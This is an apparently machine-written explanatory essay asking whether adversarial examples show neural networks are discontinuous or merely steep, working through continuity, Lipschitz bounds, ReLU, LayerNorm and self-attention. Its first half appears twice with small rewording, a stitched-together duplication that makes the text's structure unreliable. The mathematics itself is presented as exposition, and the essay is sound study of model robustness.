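# Do adversarial examples show that neural networks are discontinuous, or only highly nonlinear?

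## The 2013 claim and the terms needed to judge it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed in a small, deliberately chosen way so that a trained model mislabels it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of a panda picture that a neural network labels correctly. After someone adds a little noise that no human viewer would notice, the network labels the picture "wombat".

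People had been fooling simpler models for years before 2013. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the e-mails. In 2013, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Christian Szegedy and six colleagues, reported the surprising result that changes too faint to see could make image-recognition networks go wrong. Szegedy and his colleagues named such inputs "adversarial examples" and explained them by saying that the functions these networks learn are "fairly discontinuous". "Discontinuous" has an exact meaning in mathematics, and it is not obvious that they were using the word in that sense.

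### An image classifier as a function

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so 3,072 in all. We can treat this list as a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. We assume that each number lies between 0 and 1.

A neural network passes x through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds learned constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. A common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one real number per class, called a score or logit. The *score function* is the map from the picture to these scores. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these values over all classes.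 Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the scores alone determine which class the network predicts.

The *label map* assigns a picture to the class with the highest score. There is no label halfway between "cat" and "dog", so on a straight line from a picture labeled "cat" to one labeled "dog", the label has to jump somewhere. This is true of any classifier that uses at least two labels, including a person sorting photographs into boxes, so the question of whether neural networks are discontinuous should be about the score function. The *score gap* is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. In the example, it is 1.0 if the picture is a cat. An attacker tries to make it negative.

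"Small" also needs a definition. The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the max norm is the largest change to any one number. Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 numbers gives a max norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55, so the same perturbation can seem tiny or moderate depending on the norm. Szegedy and colleagues used L2. Serban and colleagues formally define an adversarial example as the valid picture nearest to the original, in the chosen norm, that the network labels differently, but they add that in practice the perturbation is not always minimal.

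A stored picture has only 256 possible values per colour in each pixel, so there are finitely many pictures of a given size. Every function on them is continuous, because the only picture close enough to a given picture is that picture itself. Continuity is therefore a property of the network's formula when pixels can take any real value.

### Four wordings of one finding

Szegedy and colleagues use the phrase "fairly discontinuous" in the abstract. When setting up the experiment, they describe the output unit as a "highly nonlinear" function of its input. They state as their main result that a "smoothness assumption" underlying many kernel methods (an older family of models that make predictions about a new input from its similarity to training examples) fails for deep networks. In the closing discussion, they write of the networks' "discontinuities" and suggest a comparison with the rational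 numbers.

These are different claims. A discontinuity, in the textbook sense, is a jump, and a function either has one at a given point or does not, so "fairly" is an odd modifier unless it means that there are many. A "highly nonlinear" function can still be continuous, and anyone would have agreed that deep networks were highly nonlinear before adversarial examples were discovered. Szegedy and colleagues use "smoothness assumption" to mean that the model gives a high probability to the correct class everywhere within some small radius of a training picture. This assumption doesn't involve derivatives, so even an infinitely differentiable function can violate it.

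Serban and colleagues also credit the same 2013 paper with showing that networks built from several common kinds of layer are Lipschitz continuous, a stronger property than continuity. So Szegedy and colleagues either used "discontinuous" loosely or were describing something other than the score function as a map between lists of real numbers.

### Jumps, slopes and kinks

A function f is *continuous* at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x′) is within ε of f(x) for every x′ within δ of x. The distance δ may be extremely small, even a trillionth.

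*Lipschitz* continuity puts a price on movement. It requires a single number L such that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant, global if the pairs range over all inputs and local if they stay within a stated region. One can think of it as the steepest average slope between any two points.

A *linear* function has the form w·x + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b, so its slope is the same everywhere. (The strict term is "affine", but "linear" is accepted in this literature.) A *piecewise linear* function consists of flat pieces, which may join at kinks or have jumps between them. A *smooth* function has continuous derivatives.

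Functions of one variable are enough to show that these properties come apart.

| Function | Continuous? | Lipschitz constant | Smooth? | Change from 0 to 0.001 | Change from 0 to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x) | no, jumps at 0 | none | no | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(1000x) | yes | 1000 | yes | 0.76 | 0.001 |
| 1000x | yes | 1000 | yes | 1 | 0.001 |
| absolute value of x | yes | 1 | no, kink at 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
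| square root of the absolute value of x | yes | none | no | 0.032 | 0.001 |

Near zero, sign(x), tanh(1000x) and 1000x are hard to tell apart using steps of 0.001, because one step from zero changes each of them by roughly 1. If the step is a thousand times smaller, tanh(1000x) and 1000x change by only about 0.001, while sign(x) still changes by 1.

The square root has no jump at zero, but no L is large enough for it because its slope grows without limit as one approaches zero. A step of a millionth from zero changes the square root by a thousandth, which is a slope of 1,000, and a step of a trillionth changes it by a millionth, which is a slope of a million.

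The absolute value is not smooth, but it is the gentlest function in the table, while 1000x is smooth and a thousand times steeper. So we can't judge a function's fragility by whether it is smooth. A function can also be highly nonlinear without being fragile. For example, 0.001·sin(1000x) bends constantly, but its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude and its value stays within 0.001 of zero, so changing its input has little effect on its output.

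*Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) makes the same distinction as the table does between sign(x) and tanh(1000x). The networks it considers are strictly continuous functions, but they may come to approximate discontinuous ones during training.

### What "discontinuous" could mean

On the literal reading of the 2013 claim, the score function has jumps near ordinary pictures, so at some inputs the change in the scores does not shrink to zero as the perturbation does. Evidence for this would be a component of the network that jumps, along with a demonstration that ordinary pictures lie close to the jump. A proof that every component is continuous would refute it, since a chain of continuous functions is continuous. Measurements on pairs of pictures cannot decide the question, because any finite set of distinct inputs and their outputs fits some continuous function, though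 it may be a steep one. The evidence therefore has to come from the architecture.

In *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) assume that finite networks are continuous and blame adversarial examples on that continuity rather than on discontinuity. Suppose the ideal classifier outputs −1 on one side of a boundary and +1 on the other. A continuous function has to pass through 0 between them, so somewhere close to the boundary it is off by about 1, however well it is trained. They define the target's "continuity bias" as the smallest worst-case loss that any continuous function can reach.

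This argument applies only if the classes touch, and in practice they may not. Barati and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that adversarial perturbations are up to seven times smaller than the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes. If cats and dogs stay at least a distance D apart, the distance to the nearest dog minus the distance to the nearest cat is a suitable continuous score. It is at least D on any cat, and a perturbation of size r lowers it by at most 2r, so no perturbation smaller than D/2 can turn a cat into a dog. This covers only the training pictures. All possible cats may not keep their distance from all possible dogs, and the score might label new pictures badly. Barati and colleagues reply with a topological argument that classifiers that are continuous and accurate on separate regions need not combine into one continuous classifier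 if the space of inputs has holes in it. They concede that their theorem does not show that real decision boundaries are of this kind, so the case rests on their experiments.

**The slope is too steep for the scale that matters.** On this reading, the score function has no jumps, or none that matter, but is very steep, like tanh(1000x) or 1000x. If the score gap on a clean picture is m and a perturbation of size r brings it to zero, the gap fell at an average rate of m/r. For example, a gap of 5 that vanishes within an L2 distance of 0.1 fell at an average of at least 50 per unit. Multiplying every weight and constant in the last layer by ten makes both the slopes and the gaps ten times larger but leaves every label and adversarial example unchanged, so a steep slope alone doesn't support this reading. Slopes that are large relative to the gaps do support it, if they occur over distances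 at which a person would say the picture had not changed. Large gaps together with a proof of shallow slopes around ordinary pictures would count against it, and would also mean that those pictures had no adversarial examples nearby.

For a continuous network, this reading is true almost by arithmetic, so it is safe but a bit uninformative. The remaining disagreement is about whether the function changes at a constant rate, like 1000x, or stays flat and then drops. "Highly nonlinear" suggests the second, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued soon afterwards that the problem with these networks is that they are too linear.

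**A failure of continuity relative to human perception.** Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the 2013 paper to a reading group in November 2014 and later posted his slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. One of the headings is "The Learned Classifier Isn't Perceptually Continuous". Continuity depends on how the distance between two inputs is measured, and "perceptually" means measuring it by how different two pictures look to a person instead of how far apart their pixels are. If two pictures look identical, their perceptual distance is zero, so a perceptually continuous function has to give them the same value.

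A function can fail this test without being steep. Suppose a picture has two features, x₁ and x₂, people notice only x₁, and the network's score for "cat" over "dog" is x₁ + x₂. This function is linear, with a slope of 1 in each feature. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the score is 1. Changing x₂ to −2 makes no difference that people notice, but it lowers the score to −1 and changes the label from "cat" to "dog". The perturbations of 2013 were also small in pixel values, so a network can be both too steep and perceptually discontinuous.

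Shalizi argues that people cannot tell the two pictures in an adversarial pair apart but the networks can, so people and networks must use very different features. He was unimpressed by the 2013 paper's attempt to explain the effect through Lipschitz constants, partly because Szegedy and colleagues could only bound the constant from above and partly because it is a global property rather than a local one. His own guess, which he labels speculative, is that even ten million training pictures leave big gaps around each picture, and that nothing in the training objective rewards good behaviour at small scales inside those gaps.

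He also discussed the paper alongside one by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune from the following month. They had evolved images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks label as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. I find this the best evidence for the perceptual reading because steepness does not explain it. The networks give the same label to images that look very different to people.

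## The 2013 claim and the terms needed to judge it

An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a trained model mislabels it. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A neural network labels the picture correctly, but after someone adds a little noise that no human viewer would notice, the network labels it "wombat".

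People had been fooling simpler models for years before 2013. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) traces the practice to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues got spam past linear filters by editing the text of the e-mails. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and six colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, surprisingly, changes too faint to see could make image-recognition networks misclassify images. They called the altered inputs "adversarial examples" and explained the errors by saying that the functions these networks learn are "fairly discontinuous". "Discontinuous" has an exact meaning in mathematics, but it is unclear whether they meant it in that sense.

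### An image classifier as a function

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so 3,072 in all. We can treat this list as a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. We assume that each number lies between 0 and 1.

A neural network passes x through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds learned constants, and then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to each result. A common activation is ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs one real number per class. The map from the picture to these numbers is the *score function* (practitioners call the scores logits). Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class j is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same expression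 over all classes. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for cat, dog and ship become probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest score is also the most probable.

The *label map* assigns a picture to the class with the highest score. There is no label halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the label map of any classifier that ever uses two labels has to jump somewhere. On a straight line from a picture it labels "cat" to one it labels "dog", the label must switch at some point. The same is true of a person sorting photographs into boxes. If "discontinuous" referred to labels, it would apply to every useful classifier, so the question should be about the score function. An attacker tries to make the *score gap*, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, negative. In the example, the gap is 1.0 if the picture really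 is a cat.

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the max norm is the largest change to any one number. Adding 0.01 to all 3,072 numbers gives a max norm of 0.01 but an L2 norm of about 0.55. Szegedy and colleagues used L2. Serban and colleagues formally define an adversarial example as the valid picture nearest to the original, in the chosen norm, that the network labels differently, though they add that in practice the perturbation is not always minimal.

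A stored picture has only 256 possible values per colour, so there are finitely many pictures. Every function on a finite set of separate points is continuous, because the only picture within a small enough distance of a given picture is that picture itself. Whether a network is continuous is therefore a question about its formula when the pixels can take any real value.

### Four wordings of one finding

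Szegedy and colleagues use the phrase "fairly discontinuous" in the abstract. In the body of the paper, they describe the output unit as a "highly nonlinear" function of its input. Their main result is that deep networks do not satisfy a "smoothness assumption" that underlies many kernel methods, an older family of models that base predictions on a new input's similarity to training examples. In the closing discussion, they refer to the networks' "discontinuities" and suggest a comparison with the rational numbers.

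These are different claims. A discontinuity, in the textbook sense, is a jump, and a function either has one at a given point or does not, so "fairly" is an odd modifier unless it means there are many jumps. A highly nonlinear function can still be continuous, and anyone would have agreed that deep networks were highly nonlinear before adversarial examples were discovered. The "smoothness assumption" of Szegedy and colleagues is that the model gives the correct class a high probability everywhere within some small radius of a training picture. This assumption doesn't involve derivatives, so even an infinitely differentiable function can violate it.

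According to Serban and colleagues, the same 2013 paper also showed that networks built from several common kinds of layer are Lipschitz continuous, which is a stronger property than continuity. So Szegedy and colleagues either used "discontinuous" loosely or applied it to something other than the score function as a map between lists of real numbers.

### Jumps, slopes and kinks

A function f is *continuous* at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that f(x′) is within ε of f(x) whenever x′ is within δ of x. The distance δ can be as small as needed, even a trillionth.

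*Lipschitz* continuity limits how fast the output can move. It requires a single number L such that

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

for every pair of inputs. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant, global if the pairs range over all inputs and local if they stay within a stated region. One can think of it as the steepest average slope between any two points.

A *linear* function has the form w·x + b, with fixed weights w and constant b, so its slope is the same everywhere. (The strict term is "affine", but "linear" is common in this literature.) A *piecewise linear* function consists of flat pieces that may join at kinks or have jumps between them. A *smooth* function has continuous derivatives.

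Functions of one variable are enough to show that these properties come apart.

| Function | Continuous? | Lipschitz constant | Smooth? | Change from 0 to 0.001 | Change from 0 to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x) | no, jumps at 0 | none | no | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(1000x) | yes | 1000 | yes | 0.76 | 0.001 |
| 1000x | yes | 1000 | yes | 1 | 0.001 |
| absolute value of x | yes | 1 | no, kink at 0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
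| square root of the absolute value of x | yes | none | no | 0.032 | 0.001 |

Near zero, sign(x), tanh(1000x) and 1000x are hard to tell apart if they can be probed only in steps of 0.001, because a step from zero changes each of them by roughly 1. A step a thousand times smaller changes tanh(1000x) and 1000x by only about 0.001, while sign(x) still changes by 1.

The square root function has no jump at zero, but no L is large enough for it, because its slope grows without limit as one approaches zero. A step from zero to a millionth raises the square root by a thousandth, which is a slope of 1,000. A step from zero to a trillionth raises it by a millionth, which is a slope of a million.

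The absolute value is the least steep function in the table, although it is not smooth, while 1000x is linear and smooth but a thousand times steeper. Smoothness therefore doesn't determine how sensitive a function is to small changes in its input. A function can also be highly nonlinear without being sensitive. The function 0.001·sin(1000x) bends constantly, but its slope never exceeds 1 and its value stays within 0.001 of zero, so no change to the input can change the output much.

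*Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance* (2023) states that the networks it treats are strictly continuous functions but may come to approximate discontinuous ones during training. In the same way, tanh(1000x) is continuous but approximates the discontinuous function sign(x).

### What "discontinuous" could mean

Taken literally, "discontinuous" means that the score function jumps at some inputs near ordinary pictures, so that the change in the scores there does not shrink to zero as the perturbation does. A component of the network that jumps would be evidence for this, if ordinary pictures were also shown to lie close to where it jumps. A proof that every component is continuous would refute it, because a chain of continuous functions is continuous. Measurements on pairs of pictures cannot decide the question, because any finite set of distinct inputs and their outputs fits some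 continuous function, though perhaps a steep one. The evidence therefore has to come from the architecture.

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) reverse the literal diagnosis in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*. They assume that finite networks are continuous and blame that continuity for adversarial examples. Suppose the ideal classifier outputs −1 on one side of a boundary and +1 on the other. A continuous function has to pass through 0 between them, so somewhere close to the boundary it is off by about 1, however well one trains it. They define the target's "continuity bias" as the smallest worst-case loss that any continuous function can reach.

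This example applies only if the classes touch, and in practice they may not. Barati and colleagues cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that adversarial perturbations are up to seven times smaller than the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes. When two classes are a distance D apart, one suitable continuous score is the distance to the nearest dog minus the distance to the nearest cat. The score is at least D on any cat, and a perturbation of size r lowers it by at most 2r, so no perturbation smaller than D/2 can change the label from cat to dog. This guarantee covers only the training pictures. All possible cats may not be that far from all possible dogs, and the score might label new pictures badly. Barati and colleagues reply with a topological argument that classifiers that are continuous and accurate on separate regions need not join into one continuous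 classifier if the input space has holes. They concede that their theorem does not show that this happens with real decision boundaries, so their case rests on their experiments.

A weaker reading of the 2013 claim is that the score function, whether or not it has jumps, is too steep for the scale that matters, like tanh(1000x) or 1000x. If the score gap on a clean picture is m and a perturbation of size r brings it to zero, the gap falls at an average rate of m/r. For example, a gap of 5 that falls to zero over an L2 distance of 0.1 falls at an average of 50 per unit. Multiplying every weight and constant in the last layer by ten makes both the slopes and the gaps ten times larger but leaves every label and adversarial example unchanged, so a steep slope alone is not evidence for this reading. Slopes that are large relative to the gaps, over distances at which a person would say the picture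 had not changed, do support it. Large gaps together with a proof of shallow slopes around ordinary pictures would count against it, and would also mean that those pictures had no adversarial examples nearby.

For a continuous network, this reading is true almost by arithmetic, so it is hard to dispute but a bit uninformative. The remaining disagreement is about whether the function changes at a constant steep rate, as 1000x does, or stays flat and then changes suddenly. "Highly nonlinear" suggests the sudden change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued soon afterwards that these networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear.

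The claim could also be about human perception. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the 2013 paper to a reading group in November 2014. His slides, later posted as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, include the heading "The Learned Classifier Isn't Perceptually Continuous". Continuity presupposes a measure of the distance between two inputs, and for pictures this can be how different they look to a person instead of how far apart their pixels are. If two pictures look identical, their perceptual distance is zero, and a perceptually continuous function has to give them the same value.

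A function can fail this test without being steep. Suppose a picture has two features, x₁ and x₂, people notice only x₁, and the network's score for "cat" over "dog" is x₁ + x₂. This score is linear, with a slope of 1 in each feature. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the score is 1. Changing x₂ to −2 lowers the score to −1 and flips the label, though a person sees no difference. The 2013 perturbations were also small in pixels, so a network could easily be both too steep and perceptually discontinuous.

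In his notes, Shalizi argues for the perceptual reading. People can't tell the two pictures in an adversarial pair apart but the networks can, so the networks must use very different features from the ones people use. He was unimpressed by the 2013 paper's explanation of the effect through Lipschitz constants, partly because Szegedy and colleagues could only bound the constant from above and partly because it is a global property, not a local one. He speculates that even ten million training pictures leave big gaps around each picture, and that training for good performance on such data does nothing to ensure continuity at small scales.

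He also discussed the paper alongside one by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune from the following month. They had evolved images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that networks label as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. These images are probably the best evidence for the perceptual reading, because steepness does not explain why the networks' confidence stays high across differences that look enormous to people.

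Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, formalize a similar idea. They compare the network with an "oracle", often a group of human annotators, whose labels count as the truth. The oracle and the network each extract features from a picture and then apply a simple rule to the features, so each has its own distance between pictures, d₂ for the oracle and d₁ for the network. Their central theorem is that the network is robust if and only if pictures that are close under d₂ are always close under d₁. They say the network then has the "finer" topology, though the usual term is "coarser". One feature that the network uses and the oracle ignores, like x₂ above, is enough to break the condition.

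The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the network is continuous "almost everywhere". Wang and colleagues define this to mean that two pictures within a fixed small d₁ of each other get the same label with probability one. This excludes pictures right beside the network's own decision boundary, which ordinary continuity of the scores does not do. Once those pictures are excluded, the features are the only remaining explanation for adversarial examples.

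A more general worry is that the perceptual reading comes close to restating the phenomenon, since people by definition do not notice the change in an adversarial example. The reading adds something only if perceptual distance can be measured independently of the networks' mistakes. Shalizi wondered what adversarial examples for humans would look like and suggested a psychology experiment to find them. If people also changed their answers after tiny, well-chosen alterations, human perception would be a less reliable measure than the reading assumes. The other distance, d₁, is no easier to measure. Wang and colleagues concede that a precise formula for it is difficult to derive in a deep network, so they infer its properties from how networks behave in tests.

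## Which parts of a network are continuous and which jump

Taken literally, the 2013 claim means that the score function has jumps. Whether it does depends on the network's architecture, so we can check one layer at a time, using one general fact and a short argument for each kind of layer.

A composition of two continuous functions is continuous. Suppose layer f feeds layer g, and we want g(f(x′)) to stay within ε of g(f(x)). Because g is continuous, there is a distance η such that any point within η of f(x) gives an output within ε of g(f(x)). Because f is continuous, there is a δ such that whenever x′ is within δ of x, f(x′) is within η of f(x), and so g(f(x′)) is within ε of g(f(x)). Applying this argument forty-nine times shows that a network of fifty continuous layers is continuous. The permitted distance may shrink a great deal at each step, so a continuous network can still be very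 steep.

Many networks also have branches. In a residual network, a block adds its input to its output, giving x + φ(x). The sum of two continuous functions is continuous, because the change in each term can be kept below half of the tolerance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) covers the general case by treating the network as a graph without loops and working through its nodes in order, each after the nodes that feed it. The paper's theorem is about Lipschitz constants, but the same induction works for continuity.

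### The ordinary layers

When the input of an affine map Wx + b changes from x to x′, its output changes by W(x′ − x). The length of that change is at most ‖W‖ · ‖x′ − x‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. To keep the output change below any chosen ε > 0, it is enough to keep the input change below ε/‖W‖ (if W is zero, the output never changes), so the map is continuous. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across a picture and takes a weighted sum at each position. This is also multiplication by a matrix, one with many zeros and repeated entries, so it is continuous for the same reason.

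ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. If a and b are both positive, their outputs differ by exactly as much as they do. If both are negative, the outputs are both zero. If a is positive and b is not, the outputs differ by a, which is no more than a − b. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has a denominator that is always above 1, and its slope never exceeds 1/4. (Earlier papers gave 1 as the Lipschitz constant of both the sigmoid and softmax. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact values are 1/4 and 1/2.)

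Max-pooling, which outputs the largest number in a group, is continuous. If no number in the group changes by more than r, the largest can't change by more than r either. The position of the largest number can switch suddenly without making the output jump. When (3.000, 2.999) becomes (2.999, 3.000), the output is 3.000 both times. Layers that use the position as well as the value, such as k-winners-take-all and top-k routing, can jump when that position switches.

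Softmax divides one positive continuous function by a sum of positive continuous functions. The sum is never zero, so the ratio is continuous.

The handwritten-digit classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) used affine maps, sigmoids and softmax. The paper's larger image network, AlexNet, used convolutions, ReLU and max-pooling, plus a normalisation step whose denominator cannot reach zero. All these operations are continuous, so the networks' score functions have no jumps.

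It would have been easy to build a network that did jump. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* describes a neuron with a step activation, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The trouble with such a neuron is that its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it has none, and gradient-based training needs slopes to adjust the weights. ReLU units can imitate the step, though. The function

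1000·max(0, z) − 1000·max(0, z − 0.001)

is 0 up to z = 0, climbs to 1 by z = 0.001, and stays there. Replacing 1000 with a million and 0.001 with a millionth makes the ramp a thousand times narrower, but no finite weights remove it.

### Normalisation and the small constant

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, rescales a list of numbers inside the network so that lists of very different sizes come out comparable. It subtracts the list's mean μ, divides by roughly its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

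LN(x) = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

σ² is the variance of the list and c is a small positive constant, often 0.00001. (Papers usually write c as ε, but ε is already the tolerance above.) The denominator is at least √c, so the formula is continuous everywhere.

Continuity depends on that constant. For a list of two numbers, a and −a, with γ = 1 and β = 0, the mean is 0 and the variance is a², so the first output is a/√(a² + c). With c = 0 this is a/|a|, which is −1 for every negative a, 1 for every positive a, and undefined at a = 0. No value assigned at 0 would make it continuous. With c = 0.00001 the output rises continuously from near −1 to near 1, with a slope at a = 0 of 1/√c, about 316.

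Zero variance can happen in practice. If LayerNorm follows a ReLU layer, the ReLU outputs all zeros whenever every number entering it is negative, which can hold throughout a region of inputs. At the edge of that region, one of the zeros becomes slightly positive. With c = 0, LayerNorm would scale even a tiny positive value up to full size, so its output would jump.

With the constant c above zero, LayerNorm is Lipschitz as well as continuous. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, derived a bound proportional to 1/√c. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, gives a bound equal to the largest absolute entry of γ divided by √c, which the two-number example reaches exactly at a = 0. However, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, point out that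 the official code for LipsFormer, a transformer designed to be Lipschitz, sets this constant to zero in one normalisation step, which may rule out any bound.

Batch normalisation, the usual choice in convolutional networks, is simpler. After training, it uses a stored mean and variance that do not depend on the current picture, so it is an affine map.

### Self-attention is continuous but has no global Lipschitz constant

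Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, work on a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N, each representing a token (a word or part of a word) or a patch of an image. They add a layer called self-attention, which uses learned linear maps to compute a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from each xⱼ. The layer then replaces each xᵢ with a weighted average of all the values, where the weight on vⱼ is proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) and d is the number of entries in a key.

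Self-attention is continuous because it involves only products, sums, exponentials and division by a positive total. Language models also apply a mask that keeps each position from drawing on later ones. The mask adds no jump because it sets certain weights to zero according to position, whatever the vectors contain.

But no single L limits the slope over all possible inputs. Kim and colleagues proved this by considering the case where one vector is zero. In the simplest version, each vector is a single number and the weight of xⱼ at position i is proportional to exp(xᵢxⱼ). If xᵢ = 0, all the weights are equal and the output is the plain mean. At that point, the slope of output i with respect to xᵢ is the variance of the sequence plus 1/N. The variance can be arbitrarily large, so the slope can be too.

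For the sequence (0, 1, −1), the slope at the zero is 1. For (0, 10, −10) it is 67, and for (0, 100, −100) it is about 6,667. In the last case, moving the zero to 0.05 moves the first output from 0 to about 99, because nearly all the weight shifts to the 100. The output is still continuous, because for any fixed sequence, a small enough step in the input keeps the change in output as small as required. Self-attention becomes arbitrarily steep only as its inputs grow without limit, whereas the square root in the previous section's table, which also lacks a Lipschitz constant, becomes infinitely steep at a finite input.

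The dot product in the attention weights causes the unbounded slopes. Kim and colleagues replaced it with a squared distance, making the weights proportional to exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d), and used the same learned map for queries and keys. They proved that this version is globally Lipschitz. On a task of predicting text one character at a time, with a fixed learning rate, its best test loss was 1.008, against 1.017 for the dot-product version, which failed to train beyond ten layers. Transformers do not seem to need unbounded slopes to work well, at least at that scale.

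Real inputs are bounded, since pixels lie between 0 and 1 and a language model has a finite table of embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. Any function with continuous derivatives, including dot-product attention, is Lipschitz on a closed and bounded box. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) gives this as the reason the lack of a global Lipschitz constant matters little in practice. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) concludes from a layer-by-layer analysis that a transformer's output is Lipschitz in the word embeddings when inputs are bounded. Kim and colleagues warn that such results may be of little use, because the constant can be enormous.

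A transformer can have a global Lipschitz constant even though its attention layers, taken alone, have none. In the "pre-LN" design, LayerNorm comes directly before attention, and its outputs have a limited size however large its inputs are. Attention therefore only receives vectors from a bounded region, where it is Lipschitz. Emadi uses this to prove a finite bound for a complete pre-LN layer over all inputs, assuming that the linear maps inside attention have no added constants and that dropout (the random zeroing of numbers during training) is off. The bound grows as the small constant in LayerNorm shrinks. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* concludes that a transformer has no global Lipschitz constant because its attention layers have none, but that inference doesn't hold for every design.

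A network's Lipschitz bound can be finite but extremely large. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers of 145 million parameters while enforcing Lipschitz bounds throughout. With a bound below 10, the model predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. They matched the ordinary model only by letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. They calculated this bound by combining the worst cases for each layer, and the model operated far below it. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. The bound therefore doesn't estimate how steep the model is in practice, but it shows that being Lipschitz guarantees little on its own.

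### Why the label map has to jump

The remaining step turns the scores into a label. As the previous section noted, this step has to jump in any classifier that uses at least two labels.

Suppose the label map were continuous on the box of all real-valued pictures, where two different labels are a distance of 1 apart. Then, by continuity with a tolerance of 1/2, every picture would have a neighbourhood in which the label never changed. Take a picture a that the network labels "cat" and a picture b that it labels "dog", and let x(t) = (1 − t)a + tb be the straight line between them. Let T be the largest value in [0, 1] such that the network labels x(t) "cat" for every t < T.

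- If the label at x(T) is "cat", it is also "cat" a little beyond T, so T was not the furthest point.
- If the label at x(T) is something else, it is also something else a little before T, which contradicts the choice of T.

The map from inputs to labels is not continuous. This is true of any classifier that assigns at least two labels across a connected space of inputs, meaning one that does not fall into separate pieces. Adding a "neither" class between "cat" and "dog" doesn't remove the discontinuity, because the label then has to jump from "cat" to "neither". The scores, however, change continuously. When they go from (2.001, 2.000) to (2.000, 2.001), each changes by only a thousandth, but the label flips.

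The ideal classifier, which gives every picture in the box the right label, has to jump for the same reason, so a jump in the label map cannot by itself be the defect that the 2013 paper found. Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless formally define the classifier as a map from pixel values to a discrete set of labels. They separately assume that it has a continuous loss function, a measure of error computed from the scores.

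The network's label map can be discontinuous where the ideal label map is continuous. Suppose r is small enough that every picture within radius r of some ordinary cat picture still shows a cat. The ideal label map is then constant on this ball, and therefore continuous there. If the network mislabels any picture in the ball, its label map must jump somewhere inside, by the argument above. Calling the network's map discontinuous in this sense is literally correct, but it only restates that an adversarial example exists within r, so it can't explain why one does.

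### Stored pictures and strings of tokens

The argument about the label map fails for stored pictures. Any two different pictures differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel, so they do not form a connected space, and every function on them is trivially continuous, even one that labels each of the roughly 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures by coin toss.

Many functions of real-valued pixels agree with the network on every stored picture, some with jumps and some without. The network's formula defines one of these functions, and the 2013 attack used it. Szegedy and colleagues let each pixel of the perturbed picture take any value between 0 and 1, not just whole levels. On AlexNet their average distortion was about 0.0065 per pixel, or 1.7 levels. Rounding to the nearest level moves a pixel by at most half a level, so it could undo an attack that only just crossed the boundary, but a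 slightly larger perturbation would probably survive.

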